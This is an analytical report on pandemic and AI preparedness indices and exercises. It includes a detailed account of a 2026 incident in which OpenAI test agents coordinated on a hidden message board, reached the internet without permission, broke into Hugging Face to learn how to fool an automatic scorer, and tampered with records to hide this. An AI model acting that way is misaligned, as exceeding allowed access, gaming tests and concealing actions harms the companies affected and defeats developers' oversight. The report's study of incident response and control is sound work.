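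The result also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths a researcher uses. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they tried estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the overall score was no longer linked to mortality, though the risk environment category still was. Some of the authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, but they published the unfavorable comparison.

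Geography explains some of the confusion. Boyd, Baker and Wilson's 2025 study, described in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed islands separately from other countries. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. Among islands, which in this study include the high-scoring United Kingdom, scores did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, probably because many closed their borders.

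*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used IHME data and reached a less favorable conclusion. It examined infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted each for many more conditions. None of 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful link with either. Higher trust, however, was linked to fewer infections. The model suggests that infections would have been about 40 percent lower if people in every country had trusted others at least as much as Danes do. That figure assumes that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries can't establish.

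| Study | Countries | Outcome | Adjustments | Link with readiness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36 | Combined rank for cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, May 2020 | Population size | Reverse of the expected one |
| Haider and colleagues | 26 for detection; up to 195 for deaths | Time to first case; deaths per million, July 2020 | Travel from China for detection; age and other factors for deaths | Little or none |
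| Goldschmidt | 20 | Deaths per person at several dates | Population size | Reversed, then protective |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | Under-reporting, age, income, health and environment | None meaningful |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | Under-reporting, age, income | Protective with one set of estimates, none with two others |
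| Boyd and colleagues | 189 | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | Under-reporting, age, income, corruption | Protective outside islands, none on them |

The early finding that preparation made things worse almost certainly came from bad comparisons. A modest protective effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than two favorable studies might suggest. The studies aren't fully independent, because Boyd and colleagues used data from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates. Income is also hard to separate from preparation, because a rich country can afford both a well-staffed laboratory and early vaccines.

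Even the favorable studies don't support the index's top ranking, which went to the United States. After adjustment for age, the country came 41st among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues compared. They attribute this partly to differing state policies, early rules that slowed testing, and mixed public messages. The index could measure American laboratories and plans, but it was much harder to measure whether leaders would use them well.

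### Exercise Cygnus

The GHS Index also gave credit for exercising response plans. In the data from Ledesma and colleagues, that indicator's correlation with mortality was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. The correlation may be weak because an exercise doesn't improve a response unless somebody acts on the results.

In October 2016, about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when there was no vaccine yet, up to half the population was expected to fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local organizations' plans were not coordinated, and participants doubted that care homes and home-care services could look after the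 patients hospitals would need to discharge.

The report listed 22 lessons. Officials acknowledged at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2023 hearings that they had completed work on only eight by the time COVID-19 arrived. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had taken staff away from the rest. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it, so the public couldn't press for faster progress.

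Completing all 22 would still have left a large gap. Hallett (2024) found in *Module 1*, the inquiry's first report, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its premise was that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so officials planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths. They had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that they could expand quickly. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, has said she regrets the reliance on influenza planning, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

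Cygnus was unlikely to expose this flaw because its scenario began with the virus already widespread. Ministers practiced coping with a pandemic but not deciding whether to try to stop one. Alice, a smaller British exercise held earlier in 2016, simulated a coronavirus outbreak, and its participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. That strongly supports planning for many scenarios, but officials also needed to turn what they learned from Alice into a working system.

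### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019. It started with a discussion among department staff and ended with a four-day functional exercise, in which officials carry out their roles without moving real patients or supplies. The simulated disease was H7N9 influenza that had begun to spread easily between people, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019).

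In the Crimson Contagion scenario, tourists carried the virus out of China. When authorities declared a pandemic 47 days later, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) put the toll at 7.7 million hospitalizations and 586,000 deaths.

The exercise exposed problems that recurred during COVID-19 a few months later. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and the country couldn't produce enough protective equipment. Existing funds were also too small for a severe pandemic. The administration did little about many of these problems, according to New York Times reporting relayed by HuffPost. Neither account gives the number of recommendations completed, a figure that is available for Cygnus.

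The American officials had a better excuse than the British ones because they had so little time. The functional exercise ended on August 16, 2019, and HHS dated its final report January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in those five months, but HHS could have started deciding which agency would lead before the report was finished.

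### Changes since the pandemic

The UK inquiry wanted to make exercise findings harder to ignore. It recommended that governments publish the lessons of each pandemic exercise within three months and a plan for acting on them within six, according to Civil Service World. All the reports and plans would go into one online archive.

Britain's next large test was Exercise Pegasus, whose three main days took place in September and October 2025. Dalton (2025), a health minister, told Parliament that it was the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history and involved every government department. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that an earlier discussion exercise had found problems at the local level, where 17 emergency planning groups complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources.

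In January 2026 a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that the final phase of Pegasus, on recovery, would take place in the summer and the full report would follow in the winter, according to Hansard (2026). On that timetable, the public will wait more than a year after the main exercise days to learn what went wrong. The government could count the recovery phase as part of the exercise, which would satisfy the wording of the three-month standard but not its purpose, because the weaknesses found in 2025 remain just as urgent while officials prepare another phase.

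The UK government used some early findings in its 2026 *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which sets out work to 2030. The strategy isn't a response plan and doesn't assign roles for an actual pandemic. Using the findings before publishing them is sensible, but until then outsiders can't check which problems the strategy leaves out.

WHO's member countries also amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee of countries to help with implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July.

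Naming an authority is an improvement because it makes clear who is responsible. But the new committee can only advise and assist, and a country that neglects its laboratories still faces nothing like the restrictions placed on a weak bank or nuclear plant.

### What a score is good for

Defenders of the scores say that critics tested them for something they weren't meant to do. WHO designed the JEE to help a country measure its own progress and plan its spending, not to compare it with others or forecast its deaths. Defenders argue that a laboratory is still worth having even if a bad political decision can cancel its benefit. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?*, an article on Springer Nature Communities, makes this case, describing the capacities as "necessary but not sufficient" for an effective response.

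Results from before 2020 support defenders of the scores. Boyd and colleagues cite their earlier finding that each 10-point increase in the GHS Index score was associated with a 4.8 percent decrease in the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases. The JEE scores also helped show where to spend. In the 55-country analysis, the weakest indicator concerned resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, with a median score of 1, so a health ministry could see where it was furthest behind.

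This is a good defense of the JEE, but it is less convincing for the GHS Index, whose makers published a ranking and called the top countries "most prepared". A minister will reasonably take that label as a prediction. *Explaining covid-19 performance* takes a fair middle position that the index was right that the world in general was poorly prepared but wrong about individual countries, partly because it did not account for political and social conditions.

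An AI readiness index would have the same weakness. Its makers could easily count incident-reporting laws, emergency plans and testing institutes. The United States would get credit for the Commerce Department's testing center even if the center had no permanent leader, and for a response plan even if nobody knew who would use it. Such an index could still help a government find what it lacks, as long as nobody treated a high score as evidence that its laws, plans and institutes would work together.

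Exercises can supply some of that evidence, but only if they are designed to include follow-up. Before an exercise starts, the government could decide who will receive each type of finding, how much money they can spend on fixing it and when they must repeat the failed task. It could then publish the number of overdue fixes every few months, without revealing details that would help an attacker. If Britain had done this for Cygnus, Parliament could have asked in 2018 why so many of the 22 lessons had not been fully implemented.

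## What AI exercises and real incidents have shown

The best-known exercises on AI emergencies have been discussions lasting two hours to a day. A real emergency occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The two companies contained it largely by themselves, and the most serious failures happened before the point where the exercises usually begin.

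### CISA's exercises and the playbook

CISA's four-hour exercise with private companies on June 13, 2024, drew more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services among the participants, along with the FBI, the NSA and the Defense and Justice departments.

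CISA planned to turn the lessons from its first exercise into a playbook by the end of 2024 and then test it in a second exercise. But both exercises took place before the playbook was finished, so the second may have improved the document but couldn't test the final version. CISA credits the roughly 150 specialists who attended the exercises with shaping the playbook.

The playbook, published in January 2025, describes voluntary processes for sharing information among federal agencies, companies and international partners (CISA, 2025). That is a useful result for two short meetings, because a security team can save hours if it already knows what to send and to whom. But the playbook doesn't require anyone to share information. It also deals mostly with protecting AI systems from attackers, rather than with attacks carried out by an AI system, as happened in July 2026.

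### Simulated cabinet meetings

RAND has run many more exercises than CISA. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so they averaged about 13 players. The players, who include policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

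In the scenario closest to loss of control, rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, in which players had to assess what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. Repeating a scenario is good practice because a problem that comes up with four different groups probably wasn't caused by one persuasive participant.

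The exercises have mainly produced lists of capabilities the government should build. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of proliferation, stronger biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. It also includes playbooks for using these capabilities. As in capability-based planning, someone would still have to test each capability. Harrigan's proposed defense amendment would have gone further by requiring the Pentagon to run its own exercises and write plans based on them.

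In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary.

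The exercise most like the July emergency was *Responding to the Unknown*, a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, which also produced the seven warning signs of loss of control. Players receive ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure then appear, so the players have to act while several explanations remain possible.

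### What volunteers around a table can establish

Discussion exercises are useful for exposing disagreements. If the FBI and a developer's security chief each expect the other to call the cloud company, a few hours of discussion should reveal the mismatch. Players may also find a legal question that nobody present can answer, and they exchange phone numbers.

A discussion exercise can't show whether anyone would notice the emergency, because the organizers announce it at the start. It also gives little evidence about speed, because a player can say "we would isolate the machines" in ten seconds whether the real job takes an hour or a week.

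Volunteers are also a favorable sample, since companies and officials with no interest in AI emergencies tend to stay away. Players in an exercise have nothing to lose by being frank. During the real emergency, OpenAI's executives were preparing for a possible public offering, which gives a company reasons for caution that players don't have.

### The July break-in, day by day

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

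| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity knocks out an internal service; it later repairs the service and resumes the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack by an AI agent system whose owner it doesn't know |
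| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence and find a match |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

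Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It removed the attacker and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

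OpenAI was lucky to learn of its role in the Hugging Face break-in when it did. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect itself to the break-in. A Reuters investigation, carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI recognized its role only after Hugging Face's public post. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to name them. Its own timeline also places that recognition after the post.

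One OpenAI team had already seen the message board and the unauthorized internet access in late May, about seven weeks before the alert. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication. They repaired the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. Wasil and colleagues had warned of a similar failure to escalate inside government. A hotline to a federal agency wouldn't have helped in May, because nobody at OpenAI with the authority to call seems to have recognized an emergency.

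### Two companies with half the evidence each

By July 17, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. OpenAI had signs that its agents had misbehaved but didn't know which systems they had accessed. Neither company connected the two until July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken those credentials and reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

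Comparing evidence directly on July 17 might have saved three days. CISA's playbook is meant to encourage such exchanges, and OpenAI attended the exercise that informed it. But OpenAI's account of its initial response doesn't mention the playbook or name any government agency among the organizations the company worked with.

Switching everything off also took time. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it began investigating the alert, and by July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work involving the model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. A developer with full control of its own machines and strong reason to hurry needed nine days after July 20 to stop every version. A government that orders a model stopped will depend on the developer's list of what is running, and this episode suggests the list may be incomplete.

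Public authorities had a small part in the response. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its own role, according to a source quoted in CTech. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the bureau had opened a formal investigation. By the companies' own accounts, they and their contractors contained the incident.

### What the public learned

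OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in was partly wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to obtain the solutions to a test of hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research later found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Someone relying on the July explanation might have concluded that hiding the answers would remove the reason for the break-in.

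The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined events from June 26 to July 13. They found about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the report.

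The researchers were more tightly restricted in the questions they could ask. Mission Local (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated the incident. A government would most need answers to those questions. The public therefore has an unusually detailed account of the agents' reasoning but must rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the company's own decisions.

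### The five questions applied

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. The table applies the five questions for reading a legal text to SB 53's reporting duty.

| Question | Answer for the break-in |
|---|---|
| Who bore the duty? | OpenAI, as a frontier developer |
| What would have triggered it? | An injury, a catastrophe, or a model's deception of its developer that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
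| What did OpenAI have to do? | Nothing, in the state's view, because the event fell below the threshold |
| How did it show compliance? | It filed no required report; it published accounts of its own choosing |
| What was the consequence of failing? | None under the reporting duty if the event wasn't reportable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The least clear part of that judgment is whether the agents' behavior counted as deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in July that public information didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports showed that they had, including by tampering with records of those actions. That strengthens the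 case for calling it deception, though the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to prove, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. They also say that officials need details to decide whether an event shows greater risk, but receive a report only if it does. A short notice triggered by something easier to establish, such as an AI system's unauthorized entry into another company's network, would avoid this problem.

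The EU may have had a stronger claim to a report. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, doesn't exempt tests. But the model that led the attack was never on sale in Europe, so the code may not have applied. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model played a smaller part.

### Private talks and public criticism

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" in early August, while the White House was discussing its unpublished testing framework with AI companies. The president had ordered the framework before the break-in, which partly answers that criticism. But a review before release would have missed the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Officials can reasonably keep the details of a security test secret, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't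 know which companies have agreed to take one.

Congress hasn't settled on a response. Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police". Senator Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing, which he welcomed, but that he wanted "a little more process around it". The July events support Hawley's position, because the public still lacks an independent account of what OpenAI's managers knew, even though the company cooperated with outsiders more than the law required.

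This incident looks less like a freak event because Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar ones. Neither company's incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI now supports strengthening that law.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general had more effect than the reporting law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked it for information, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California had also opened an investigation, and it sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

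Before the suit, OpenAI said that no human had directed the agents' actions and that it had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It called the attack unprecedented in July and a "warning shot" in August, and says it has since added stronger isolation and monitoring.

Foreseeability will probably depend on what happened in the weeks before July 11. The May sightings and the July 5 incident seem to support the state's case. OpenAI can argue that the people who resumed the tests didn't understand what another team had seen, but a court might treat that as a failure of the company's own procedures. If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, those documents could answer questions that the outside researchers had agreed not to ask.

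### A week of outages

Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The White House Situation Room responded to the aviation fault, according to a Fortune headline. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

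Officials had to answer three questions at once: whether someone had attacked, whether the failures had a common cause, and whether AI was involved. The third had no simple answer because organizations have been rushing to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs, so AI contributed indirectly to at least one outage without attacking anything.

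A cluster of failures is weak evidence of a common cause unless officials know how often large failures normally happen. In a hypothetical country with 100 independent outages of this size each year, a calendar week with five or more would occur in about nine years out of ten. With only 20 a year, such a week would occur by chance less than once in 300 years. An office that kept a consistent count of past outages could tell a president which situation the country was in.

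The November statements were suitably cautious. "No evidence of a cyberattack" describes only what investigators have found so far, and the equivalent statement about OpenAI's agents in July would have been true until July 20. An emergency plan that starts only after someone confirms AI's role would have started too late in July. A plan that starts automatically when AI is suspected could have sent specialists to investigate ordinary faults in November, but that would do much less harm than starting late, as long as the first steps are only to preserve records and compare evidence.

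### What the exercises assumed

RAND's players begin as the president's senior advisers, already facing a crisis. The July attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI knew about it, so a cabinet committee could not have stopped it. The decisions that could have helped were for engineers and managers to make in May and early July. For an attack this fast, an exercise inside a developer that starts with one strange log entry would test more of the response than another simulated cabinet meeting.

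The larger RAND scenarios are still useful because a global attack could last long enough for national leaders' decisions to matter, and the events of July provide no evidence about how those leaders would perform. Those events do suggest that leaders would start with worse information than players in the exercises receive, because the facts would be spread among companies that might not know they were investigating the same event.

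Exercises also tend to assume that the responders' tools will work. When Hugging Face's staff gave records of the attack to commercial frontier models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also avoided sending stolen credentials outside the company. Officials who want to restrict Chinese models should take this use into account. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. After the break-in, OpenAI gave the company access to its program for trusted cyber defenders. Hospitals and utilities could apply for such access now and test it in a drill with harmless but realistic attack records.
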